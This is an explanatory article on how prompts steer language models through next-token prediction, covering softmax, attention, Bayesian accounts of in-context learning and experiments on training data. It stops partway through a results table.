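# How a prompt steers a language model: task descriptions and examples as material for next-token prediction

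## How a model turns a prompt into a continuation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word-part in a fixed list comes next. Engineers train the network on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and in the first and longest stage of training they score it only on its predictions. Yet when such a model is given the line "Translate English to French: cheese =>", it often continues with "fromage". The example comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's model GPT-3. Typing the line changes nothing in the network, and the same network, given other lines, will sort film reviews into positive and negative or name the author of a book. Researchers have tried to explain this by applying probability theory, training small models on artificial data,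 rewording and scrambling prompts, and altering the network's internal signals while it runs.

### Tokens and probabilities

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a token as a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Text in other languages has more tokens per word. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and 27 tokens, three of them for "Energieinhalt".

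The context is all the tokens the model conditions on when it predicts the next one, including those it has already generated. For any context, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin use the context "So long and thanks for" as an example, with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

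Probabilities for single tokens also yield probabilities for whole texts. As a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out, the chain rule of probability turns next-word distributions into a distribution over strings:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The same multiplication gives the probability of a continuation, the text generated after the prompt. Suppose that "fromage" consists of two tokens, "from" and "age", and take some invented numbers. After "Translate English to French: cheese =>" the model gives "from" a probability of 0.86. Once "from" stands in the context, "age" has a probability of 0.985. The probability of "fromage" is then 0.86 × 0.985, or 0.847. (Not all of the remainder is error, since "le fromage" is a fair answer too and starts with a different token.)

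Now change the words before "cheese". The figures below are again invented.

| Text before the continuation | Probability of "from" | Probability of "age" after "from" | Probability of "fromage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate English to French: cheese => | 0.86 | 0.985 | 0.847 |
| Translate English to Spanish: cheese => | 0.02 | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| cheese => | 0.04 | 0.700 | 0.028 |
| sea otter => loutre de mer, cheese => | 0.80 | 0.980 | 0.784 |

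Even the second number falls in the third row, because without any sign of French the letters "from" may well be the English word. The last row contains no instruction, only a French translation of another animal's name, yet it does nearly as well as the first.

The same weights produce all four rows, so the model is one mathematical function given a different prompt as input each time. Weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, only the context and the activations change from row to row. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes on its way from input to output.

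### The training loss

The weights get their values in pretraining. At each position in a training text, the network receives the true text up to that point and computes a distribution over the next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Training minimises the average:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Here T is the number of positions, and the sum runs over all of them. If a training page contained the cheese line followed by "fromage", a model with the probabilities above would have a loss of 0.151 on "from" and 0.015 on "age" (in natural logarithms). A model that assigned "from" a probability of only 0.02 would have a loss of 3.9 on that token. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and the process repeats over billions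 or trillions of tokens. The network's own predictions never enter the text during this stage, so after a wrong prediction at one position, it still receives the correct token at the next.

The formula treats "from" on a vocabulary page exactly as it treats "the" in a novel.

### The generation loop

Producing text requires one more ingredient, a rule for choosing a token from the distribution. The whole procedure is short:

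1. The network computes the next-token distribution for the current context.
2. The rule picks one token.
3. The program appends that token to the context.
4. The program returns to the first step, and stops when the model generates a special end marker or the text reaches a set length.

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Random sampling picks each token according to its probability, so "from" would come out in about 86 of 100 runs. Most systems use something in between. In temperature sampling, the program divides all the logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.

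Each sampled token becomes part of the context for all later ones. If the sampler happens to pick a token that begins a joke about cheese, the next distribution is over continuations of that joke. So the first few tokens of an answer can determine what kind of text follows.

A base model is one that has only been through pretraining, such as the version of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested. The assistants most people know have also been post-trained, a process that Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining but computing it only on the response tokens. Preference alignment makes responses that people or other models preferred more probable and those they rejected less probable. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable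 answers, such as mathematics, rewards correct results. These stages change the weights but not the generation loop. A chat program joins the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's message into one string, and the model continues that string.

### The parts of a prompt

The prompt is the part of the context supplied before generation starts. Lapata, in *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, reproduces the full version of GPT-3's translation example, which has three kinds of part:

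| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task description | Translate English to French: |
| Demonstration | sea otter => loutre de mer |
| Demonstration | peppermint => menthe poivrée |
| Demonstration | plush giraffe => girafe peluche |
| Query | cheese => |

A task description, or instruction, is a statement of what the model should do. A demonstration is a worked example with an input and its output. The query is the last input, for which the model must supply the output. Lapata adds another variable, the template that joins these parts. Here the template is an arrow, but a writer could instead put "English:" and "French:" before the two halves of each pair.

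Prompting is called zero-shot when the prompt contains no demonstrations and few-shot when it contains a few. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its 2,048-token context window. They compared this with fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, which retrains the weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a single task. They noted that zero-shot prompting is sometimes unfairly hard, even for people. Someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash cannot tell from the request which columns to include, but a single example would show them.

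Brown and colleagues used the term in-context learning for a change in what a model does because of its context while its weights stay fixed. Despite the word "learning", they left open in a footnote whether the model acquires a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern it met in training. Later researchers have treated these as two separate processes. In task recognition, the model uses the context to pick out a task it can already do, as when three French words are enough to indicate translation. In task learning, the model uses the context to acquire a mapping from inputs to outputs that it did not already have, such as a newly invented arbitrary code. In both cases, the effect lasts only while the demonstrations remain in the context.

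### How a late position uses early text

The cheese prompt ends in an arrow, and so would a prompt about Spanish or capital cities. The model computes its prediction from a vector, a list of numbers, at that last position, so information about "French" and "cheese" must reach it from earlier positions in the prompt.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that first replaces each token with a vector encoding the token and its place in the sequence. In GPT-3 this vector has 12,288 numbers. Each position keeps its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study by the AI company Anthropic (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers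 unless one of them cancels it out.

The other device is the attention head, which copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The remaining machinery of a layer, a feedforward network, works on each position separately. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), sets out what a head computes for a position *i*:

- The head multiplies the vector at position *i* by one learned matrix, and the vector at each position up to and including *i* by another. The dot product of the two results, divided by a constant, is a score for how relevant each of those positions is to position *i*.
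- A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
- The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by a third matrix, which selects what to copy, and averages the results using these weights.
- A fourth matrix converts the average into a form that the head can add to the residual stream at position *i*.

Suppose a head at the arrow's position computes a score of 3 for "French", 2 for "cheese" and −1 for "Translate". If we leave out the other tokens, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The arrow's vector then receives mainly what the head extracts from "French", with a smaller share from "cheese". Other heads in the same layer use different matrices, so one of them may draw almost entirely on "cheese". The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads.

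A transformer uses the earlier parts of a prompt through its attention layers. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with none, which can predict the next token only from the present one. After an arrow, it would give the same distribution whatever came before. With even one attention layer, a head can connect an early token to the present one and raise the probability of a third. For instance, if "French" appears early in the prompt and the present token is an arrow, the head can make French-looking tokens more likely.

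Stacked layers can do more, because a head may copy from a vector that already holds information from other positions. Early layers could add to the vector at "French" the information that the word follows "Translate English to". A head in a later layer that copies from this position to the arrow would then carry some information about the whole instruction. Heads copy only from earlier positions to later ones, so the model can use "French" when processing "cheese", but the vector at "French" never contains anything about "cheese". After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the arrow into one logit per token, and the softmax turns these logits into the distribution that yields the token "from".

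This is what the architecture makes possible. Which of the possible routes a trained model actually uses is a matter for experiment.

### Why the result is puzzling

Attention allows the word "French" to influence the token after the arrow, but it doesn't explain why that influence should produce a translation. No term in the training loss refers to tasks, instructions or correct answers.

Jurafsky and Martin suggest that answers are probable continuations of questions because the web is full of question lists with answers attached. After a question about the author of *The Origin of Species* and a marker that an answer comes next, "Charles" is a likely token, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". That must be part of the explanation, but it is incomplete because instructions occur in many kinds of text, which can continue differently. "Translate English to French: cheese =>" might come from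 a glossary, where "fromage" follows. It might equally come from a worksheet, where the next line is another exercise, "bread =>", or from a forum, where someone replies that they won't do the poster's homework.

A model can have low loss without reliably following instructions. Suppose that in the training text, a line stating an exercise is followed by the answer 60% of the time, by a second exercise 30% of the time and by a forum reply 10% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.90. A model that gives the answer a probability of 0.98 and the two alternatives 0.01 each has an average loss of 1.85, so pretraining would push its weights towards the first model's distribution. Jurafsky and Martin report that early GPT models did sometimes continue an instruction with another instruction.

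Success on tasks that are rare or absent in the training text is hard to explain by how often particular strings appear on the web. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two such tasks, removing random symbols from the middle of words and using a made-up word after a single definition.

The forum post *My understanding of LLMs* asks how a network trained on next-word prediction can handle the intended task so well, and what happens inside it when it switches from one task to another. These two questions call for different evidence. To learn what a model computes when it reads a prompt, researchers can keep its weights fixed, change the prompt or the activations, and observe the output. Why training gave the model this ability depends on the loss and the training text, so researchers can test an answer by working out what good prediction requires or by training new models on different text.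 They could trace the exact heads that carry "French" to the arrow without learning which property of the web text led to those heads, or prove that good prediction requires telling glossaries from worksheets without learning which components of a network do it.

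## Theory: prediction as inference about which task the text performs

To predict what follows the cheese line, a reader has to estimate which kind of page the line is on, such as a glossary or a worksheet, and what that kind of page would contain next. Several theories of in-context learning start from probability theory's exact rule for combining these two estimates. Researchers call these theories Bayesian because they use Bayes' rule to estimate the kind of page.

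### The mixture formula

Suppose that every document in the training text performs one task *t* from a fixed list, such as translating into French or defining English words. The task is a latent variable, meaning that it shapes the words on the page without appearing among them. The probability of an answer is then a sum over the tasks:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ p(answer | t, query) × p(t | prompt)

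The first factor is the probability of the answer if the text performs task *t*. It contains only the query and not the whole prompt, on the assumption that the demonstrations have nothing more to add once the task is known. The second factor is the posterior probability of the task, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

p(t | prompt) = p(prompt | t) × p(t) / Σₛ p(prompt | s) × p(s)

Here p(t) is the prior, the share of training text that performs task t. The likelihood, p(prompt | t), is the probability that text that performs t would contain the words of the prompt.

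Nobody programs this formula into a language model. The reason to expect something like it lies in the training loss. Take one context, let p be the true frequencies of the tokens that can follow it, and let q be the model's distribution. The model's average loss in that context is

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by reproducing the true frequencies. In text that mixes tasks, the mixture formula gives those frequencies, so a model whose loss is close to the minimum must make predictions that are, on average, close to the formula's.

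Low average loss constrains a model's behaviour in common contexts but barely constrains it in rare ones. If a certain kind of context makes up one position in a million, an excess loss of 5 there, which is a very bad prediction, raises the average loss by only 0.000005. Lists of demonstrations followed by a query are probably among the rare contexts on the web.

### A worked example

This example uses three tasks and a new set of invented numbers. The description is "Translate English to French:" and the demonstration is "sea otter => loutre de mer".

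| | French translation | Spanish translation | English definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood of the description | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Likelihood of the demonstration | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

This example assumes that the query "cheese" is equally likely under all three tasks. With the description alone, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood below it, which gives 0.01, 0.00015 and 0.000475. These add up to 0.010625, so the posterior probability of French translation is 0.01/0.010625, or 94.1%. If the description and the demonstration are independent given the task, their likelihoods multiply. The example also assumes that "fromage" has a probability of 0.9 when the task is French translation and 0 otherwise.

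| Prompt before the query | Probability that the task is French | Probability of "fromage" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Description | 0.941 | 0.847 |
| Demonstration | 0.980 | 0.882 |
| Description and demonstration | 0.9999 | 0.900 |

In this calculation, a description is evidence about the text, just as a demonstration is, and has no special status as a command. A description works because people rarely write "Translate English to French:" above a list of definitions. The calculation also shows why a good demonstration may add little to a good description. By the last row, the task is practically certain, and the remaining 10% of the probability belongs to other possible French answers.

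The same arithmetic is simpler with odds. The prior odds of French to definition are 2 to 95. The description is 1,000 times as likely under French as under definition, and the demonstration is 3,000 times as likely, so the odds become about 63,000 to 1 in favor of French. If we take logarithms, the contributions of the prior, the description and the demonstration add.

### When prompts do not look like training text

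In the example, the prompt is an ordinary piece of training text, but prompts usually aren't. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a predictor can still identify the task from such a prompt. They consider the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". Biographies on the web tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from one person's nationality to another person's name, as this prompt does.

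In their model of the training text, each document has a latent concept θ, which plays the part of the task. The concept sets the parameters of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves from one unseen state to the next and emits a token from each. In a biography the states might stand for name, nationality and occupation, and θ determines how likely each is to follow another. The probability of a document is

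p(document) = ∫ p(document | θ) p(θ) dθ

This is the mixture formula again, with an integral because the concepts may form a continuous range. A prompt is generated differently from training text. A single concept θ* generates all *n* demonstrations, which are separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Each demonstration is *k* tokens long, with the output as its last token, and starts independently of the text before it. Every transition between demonstrations is therefore improbable as training text, and it may be more probable under some wrong concept than under θ*.

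Xie and colleagues compare each rival θ with θ* by the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration:

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

Relative to θ*, the likelihood of the rival is exp(n × rₙ(θ)). If rₙ(θ) settles at a negative value, the rival's share of the posterior shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. The distinguishability condition guarantees this. It requires that for every rival θ

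Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

The term KLⱼ measures how differently the two concepts predict the *j*-th token of a demonstration from the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all *k* tokens. The two terms on the right bound the misleading evidence at the start of each demonstration and at the delimiter. If the tokens of a demonstration supply 2 units of evidence against a rival (in natural logarithms) and the misleading evidence is at most 0.5, the net gain is at least 1.5 per demonstration on average. After ten demonstrations, the rival's relative likelihood has fallen to about e⁻¹⁵ (three in ten million) or less. If the bound on misleading evidence were 2.5 instead, the condition would fail.

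The main theorem says that under this condition, and some regularity assumptions about the process, as *n* grows without limit

argmax over y of p(y | Sₙ, x) → argmax over y of p*(y | x)

Here Sₙ is the set of demonstrations, x is the query, p is the training distribution and p* is the distribution that generated the prompt. The most probable continuation of the odd-looking prompt becomes the most probable answer under the task itself, and no predictor could then make fewer errors.

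The theorem covers only the top answer, not its exact probability. It also assumes that the predictor fits the training distribution perfectly and that the concept θ* belongs to the family behind the training text. Rival concepts that are too similar to θ* to meet the condition also make similar predictions. For this case, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the excess error shrinks as demonstrations get longer. Longer demonstrations help because their input tokens are also evidence about the concept. This is one possible reason why demonstrations with random labels can still improve performance.

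### The GINC experiment

Xie and colleagues then built a small artificial dataset, GINC, to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor. Five concepts generated 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time and has no attention layers, and gave them prompts with 0 to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. The results below are for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens.

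| Network | Loss on unseen training-type text | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM did best, although its loss was slightly higher than that of the two larger transformers. The ability therefore does not require attention, at least in this small setting. The table also supports the caveat about averages, since networks with nearly the same loss differ by more than ten percentage points on prompts.

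Extra demonstrations did not help when all the training documents came from a single concept. They also did not help when the training data contained random transitions, so that it included every pair of neighbouring tokens but no concept to infer. These two results are the experiment's best evidence for the theory, because they tie the ability to learn from demonstrations to the mixture of concepts and not just to varied text.

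Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The theory allows some effect of order, because the training distribution does not treat the demonstrations as independent, but it does not predict one this large. In a variant with 12 concepts, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, and it recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format was at first more distracting than informative.

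The networks failed completely on prompts from concepts outside the original five. Real models can do better. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the framework describes a test in which GPT-3 learned an arbitrary mapping, from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports, almost perfectly from demonstrations. This should not happen if inference only selects among tasks in the training text. The post suggests that a concept may combine several latent variables, so that a model could infer a new combination of familiar parts, such as relabelling applied to new categories. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any success on a new task could count as a new combination. How a model behaves on new tasks also depends on the diversity of tasks in its training.

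### The martingale test

A stricter test is to look for a property that every Bayesian predictor has and see whether language models have it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, chose the martingale property. It applies to exchangeable data, in which the order of the observations carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. After *n* observations, a Bayesian predictor of such data must satisfy

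p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

for every *k*. The next observation and a much later one have the same distribution, as far as the predictor can tell now. To obtain the right-hand side from a language model, a researcher lets it generate the observations in between, reads off its prediction for the later one, and averages over many such runs.

If a coin lands heads in 15 of 50 flips, a Bayesian who began by treating all biases as equally likely gives the next flip a 16/52 chance of heads, or about 0.308. If this predictor then invents the result of flip 51, its chance of heads for flip 52 rises to 17/53 after an invented head and falls to 16/53 after an invented tail. Weighted by the probabilities of those two results, the average is still exactly 16/52. Invented data add no information about the coin, so they cannot shift a coherent prediction on average. Falck and colleagues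 call such a shift an introspective hallucination. It would matter if a drug company let a model fill in the missing half of a clinical trial.

They tested two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on three types of artificial data. They then checked whether statistics of the generated sequences fell within the range expected from a Bayesian reference model.

| Data | Observed, then generated | Result |
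|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50, then 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coin flips | 50, then 100 | Frequent departures |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100, then 50 | Clear departures for all models but GPT-3.5, which departed in other settings |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80, then 40 | Departures for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

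Another test measured how fast the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias fell as they saw more flips. Uncertainty fell more slowly than Bayesian inference implies for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a trained network can only approximate inference, and that small lapses build up over a generated sequence. With a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, kept the sequences fairly short and removed outliers, so such lapses do not easily explain the failures on normally distributed numbers. They also suggest that instruction tuning may be why GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on coin flips. The argument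 from the training loss does not cover models after such tuning.

The strongest reply is that most text is not exchangeable, because its order matters. A column of numbers on a web page may follow a trend, or it may end and be followed by prose, and a predictor with low loss should allow for this. Xie and colleagues' own mixture of hidden Markov models does not treat demonstrations as exchangeable, so an ideal predictor for that mixture could fail the martingale test. The test rules out only that these models treat the data as a statistician would want, as independent draws from one fixed source.

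But this reply can make the claim untestable, because one can write any probability distribution over texts as a mixture, if necessary with a separate "task" for every text. If the latent tasks may be anything, every language model is Bayesian and the claim has no content. It becomes testable only when someone specifies the tasks and their likelihoods in advance.

### Predicting how belief changes

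The models in that study date from 2020 to 2023. Later studies of newer models have mostly tested how closely their probabilities follow a specified Bayesian formula. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) wrote such a formula for the instruction-tuned model Llama 3.1 8B in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain statements. Before each question, they placed up to 128 similar exchanges, all answered as a persona the model would not normally adopt, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They recorded the probability of the answer that fits the persona.

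They combined this with activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. The vector was the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. The proposal is that demonstrations act as evidence and steering acts as a change to the prior, so that the two add up in the log odds of the persona:

log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

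Here *m* is the strength of the steering, *N* the number of demonstrations and *b* the log of the prior odds, while *a*, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The probability of the persona's answer follows an S-shaped curve in the log odds. It stays low through the first few demonstrations, then rises quickly and levels off.

With invented constants b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the log odds reach zero when the square root of N is 4, so the persona reaches even odds at 16 demonstrations. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds lowers this number to 4. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants on some steering strengths and predicted the probabilities at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas. For the number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds, the correlation was 0.97. Results were similar for a task without personas,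 in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had swapped meanings.

The fit is impressive for a rule with four constants, but two features of the fit weaken the Bayesian reading. First, independent pieces of evidence should add up in proportion to N, but the measured curves rise more slowly. The exponent 1−α accounts for this, which makes the rule a discounted form of Bayes. Second, the S-shape by itself is weak evidence, because the softmax turns any steady increase in the difference between two logits into an S-shaped probability curve, whatever the increase represents. The separate, additive contributions of demonstrations and steering are stronger evidence, since the softmax does not guarantee them.

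The rule also describes averages over many prompts better than it describes single responses. Steering worked only at one or a few layers, its effect became irregular at high strengths, and it had no clear effect in some other models, including Phi-4-mini.

### Task descriptions as priors

The prompts in these studies conveyed the task mainly through demonstrations. The Stanford AI Lab post proposes that the framework could treat a task description as an explicit observation of the latent concept, but leaves the details to later research. Two papers from 2026 supply some of those details.

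Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, model a description as a prior over tasks. This agrees with the worked example, where the description raises French from 0.02 to 0.941 and the demonstration can then take 0.941 as its starting point. Nguyen and colleagues characterise a description by two properties. Its specificity is how little it leaves open if it is about the right task, and its reliability *p* is the probability that it is about the right task at all. A description that might be outdated or meant for something else gives the prior

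p × Q(description) + (1 − p) × Q(baseline)

where Q(description) is the distribution over tasks that the description indicates and Q(baseline) is the distribution without it.

The value of a task description can be measured in demonstrations. In one mathematical setting, a task is a list of *d* hidden weights, and each demonstration shows an input together with the weighted sum of its entries, plus noise. A fully reliable description gives a guess at each weight with precision *c*, the inverse of the guess's variance, which leaves a prediction error of d/c. Without a description, and with little prior knowledge, the error after *t* demonstrations is d/(t − d − 1). The two errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, so with d = 5 and c = 100 the description is worth about 106 demonstrations.

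That value falls sharply if one description in ten is about the wrong task. The same description is then worth 4.7 demonstrations on its own, and more detail would hardly help, because nothing else in the prompt indicates whether it describes the right task. When the prompt also contains 100 demonstrations, which can confirm or contradict the description, the description is worth a further 83.5 demonstrations.

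Small transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained on this kind of problem came close to the optimum. In one case, a description gave them as much information as 14.3 demonstrations, compared with an ideal of 16.1. They also learned from their training data how reliable descriptions were. Those trained on data with 90% reliable descriptions gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was correct. A predictor should behave this way if its priors come from the frequencies in its training text. Priors can also come from the context, as in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), where a transformer learns to take its prior from related datasets placed before the target task.

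For ready-made language models, the results depended on whether the model reasoned, meaning that it generated text for itself before answering. Nguyen and colleagues showed six models a few numbers from a noisy source and a sentence about the source's mean, for example that this mean was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. The most specific descriptions improved the predictions of a Bayesian predictor with the same information as much as 34.6 demonstrations would. None of the five models that could answer without reasoning got even a third of that benefit when they did so. With reasoning, four of the six models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B) came within 0.3 of the Bayesian predictor's typical error of about 9.4.

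In another version, the prompt specified a 10% chance that the description was wrong. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 again matched the Bayesian predictor, for which the description was now worth 5.0 demonstrations. Without reasoning, both models gained about as much from the description as from one demonstration.

A model that reasons can write out the weighted average in words and then copy the result. Its success may therefore show that it can apply statistics when it has room to calculate, rather than that it weighs evidence implicitly in a single prediction. The theory is about single predictions, and on this task they were far from optimal. However, weighting numbers by their stated precision is much less common in web text than telling French from Spanish, so the training loss gives little reason to expect good performance.

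Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, examine descriptions whose wording the training text never paired with the intended task. A speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", while a model has mostly met the word in code, where it means "undo". Their analysis rests on how the likelihood of a prompt factorises:

p(prompt | t) = p(description | t) × p(query | t) × Πₙ p(xₙ, yₙ | t)

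The description contributes one factor and each demonstration adds another, so enough informative demonstrations will outweigh a misleading description. If the description in the worked example were "Translate English to Spanish:", with a likelihood of 0.5 under Spanish and 0.005 under French, it would lower the odds of French against Spanish from 2:3 to 1:150. One French demonstration, which is 300 times as likely under French, would raise them to 2:1, and a second one like it would raise them to 600:1.

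If a wording has zero probability under the right task, Bayes' rule permanently excludes that task. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a model extends its scores smoothly from familiar wordings to unfamiliar ones, and their guarantee holds only to the extent that real models do this. They tested the idea on Qwen3-235B with three-digit additions written with the wrong operator. When every demonstration used "×" but gave the sum, the probabilities of the correct digits became steadily less sensitive to further demonstrations. When the wrong operator varied between demonstrations, those probabilities continued to make large jumps even after many demonstrations. This fits the factorisation, in which each new misleading label adds another factor of misleading evidence.

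Demonstrations also differ in how well they separate one task from another. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", but "Australia → Sydney" fits only the second. In a test by Tong and colleagues that matched countries with sports, Qwen3-30B reached 56% accuracy with eight demonstrations that singled out one rule and 16% with eight ambiguous ones.

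### Behaving like Bayes and computing a posterior

All these results concern a model's inputs and outputs. A further claim is that the network internally represents the probabilities of tasks, updates them using evidence in the prompt, and uses them to weight the predictions for each task. The argument from the training loss does not support this claim, because the loss depends only on outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that an ideal sequence model approximates the Bayesian prediction but does not apply Bayes' rule to an explicit list of priors when it runs.

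Different procedures can produce the same outputs, so an observer who sees only a network's answers cannot always tell which procedure it used. For weighted-sum tasks, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that the Bayesian estimate of the weights is the same as the estimate from ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A network could reach that estimate through something like gradient descent on the demonstrations, without representing the probabilities of different tasks.

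Failing the martingale test also doesn't refute the further claim, because a network might hold a usable estimate of the task but update it too slowly or convert it badly into token probabilities.

Interventions on activations are more informative here than outputs alone. Bigelow and colleagues' steering results fit the idea that a direction in the activations encodes the log odds of a persona, but a vector that pushed the model towards the persona's answers without representing any belief could have much the same effect. Tang and colleagues took activations from a run of Llama 3 8B with consistent demonstrations and inserted them into a run with corrupted ones. Replacing about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and replacing the remaining dimensions restored none. Information about the task is evidently concentrated in a small part of the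 activations, which could equally hold a posterior over tasks or only the single best guess. Tang and colleagues state that their statistical theory does not prove how a transformer carries out the inference. Bigelow and colleagues likewise leave open where in the network the likelihoods would be computed, and by what algorithm.

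## Experiments on training data: what makes the ability appear

If the training text mixes tasks, a predictor with low loss should use the prompt to identify the task. This argument doesn't show which features of the text matter or how many tasks are enough. To find out, researchers change the training data, train a model on it and test how the model responds to a prompt.

### Tasks in ordinary web text

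Part of the case for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was that web pages already contain demonstrations of tasks. Radford and colleagues (2019) introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They reasoned that a system that performs many tasks has to model p(output | input, task), and that ordinary language can express the task, input and output as one sequence of symbols. A translation example could be the phrase "translate to french" followed by an English text and its French translation.

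They also listed translations between English and French that occurred naturally in GPT-2's training set. A writer might, for instance, quote a French saying and add its meaning in brackets. Such material was rare because the researchers had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. To get GPT-2 to translate, they used an early few-shot prompt, with several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence" followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign.

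The list shows that the web contains translations, but testing whether the model's ability depends on them requires comparing the model with one trained on text without translations.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. Few web pages contain lists of inputs and outputs like those in a few-shot prompt, but many contain pairs of phrases built on the same template. The researchers call such a pair a parallel structure and define it as two phrases in the same stretch of text that follow the same distribution. One example is a medical text that contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013".

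To find these pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one gradient step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this improved its prediction of the later one:

strength = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

Here x is the last token of the later phrase, c is the text before it, and w and w′ are the weights before and after the step. If training on one phrase helps with the other, the two probably belong to the same "task". In the highest-scoring pairs, Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued pretraining four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered text and tested the models with 64 to 128 demonstrations on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the last word of the input. The table gives average accuracy in percentage points above chance.

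| Model | Weights | Clean text | Parallel structures disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
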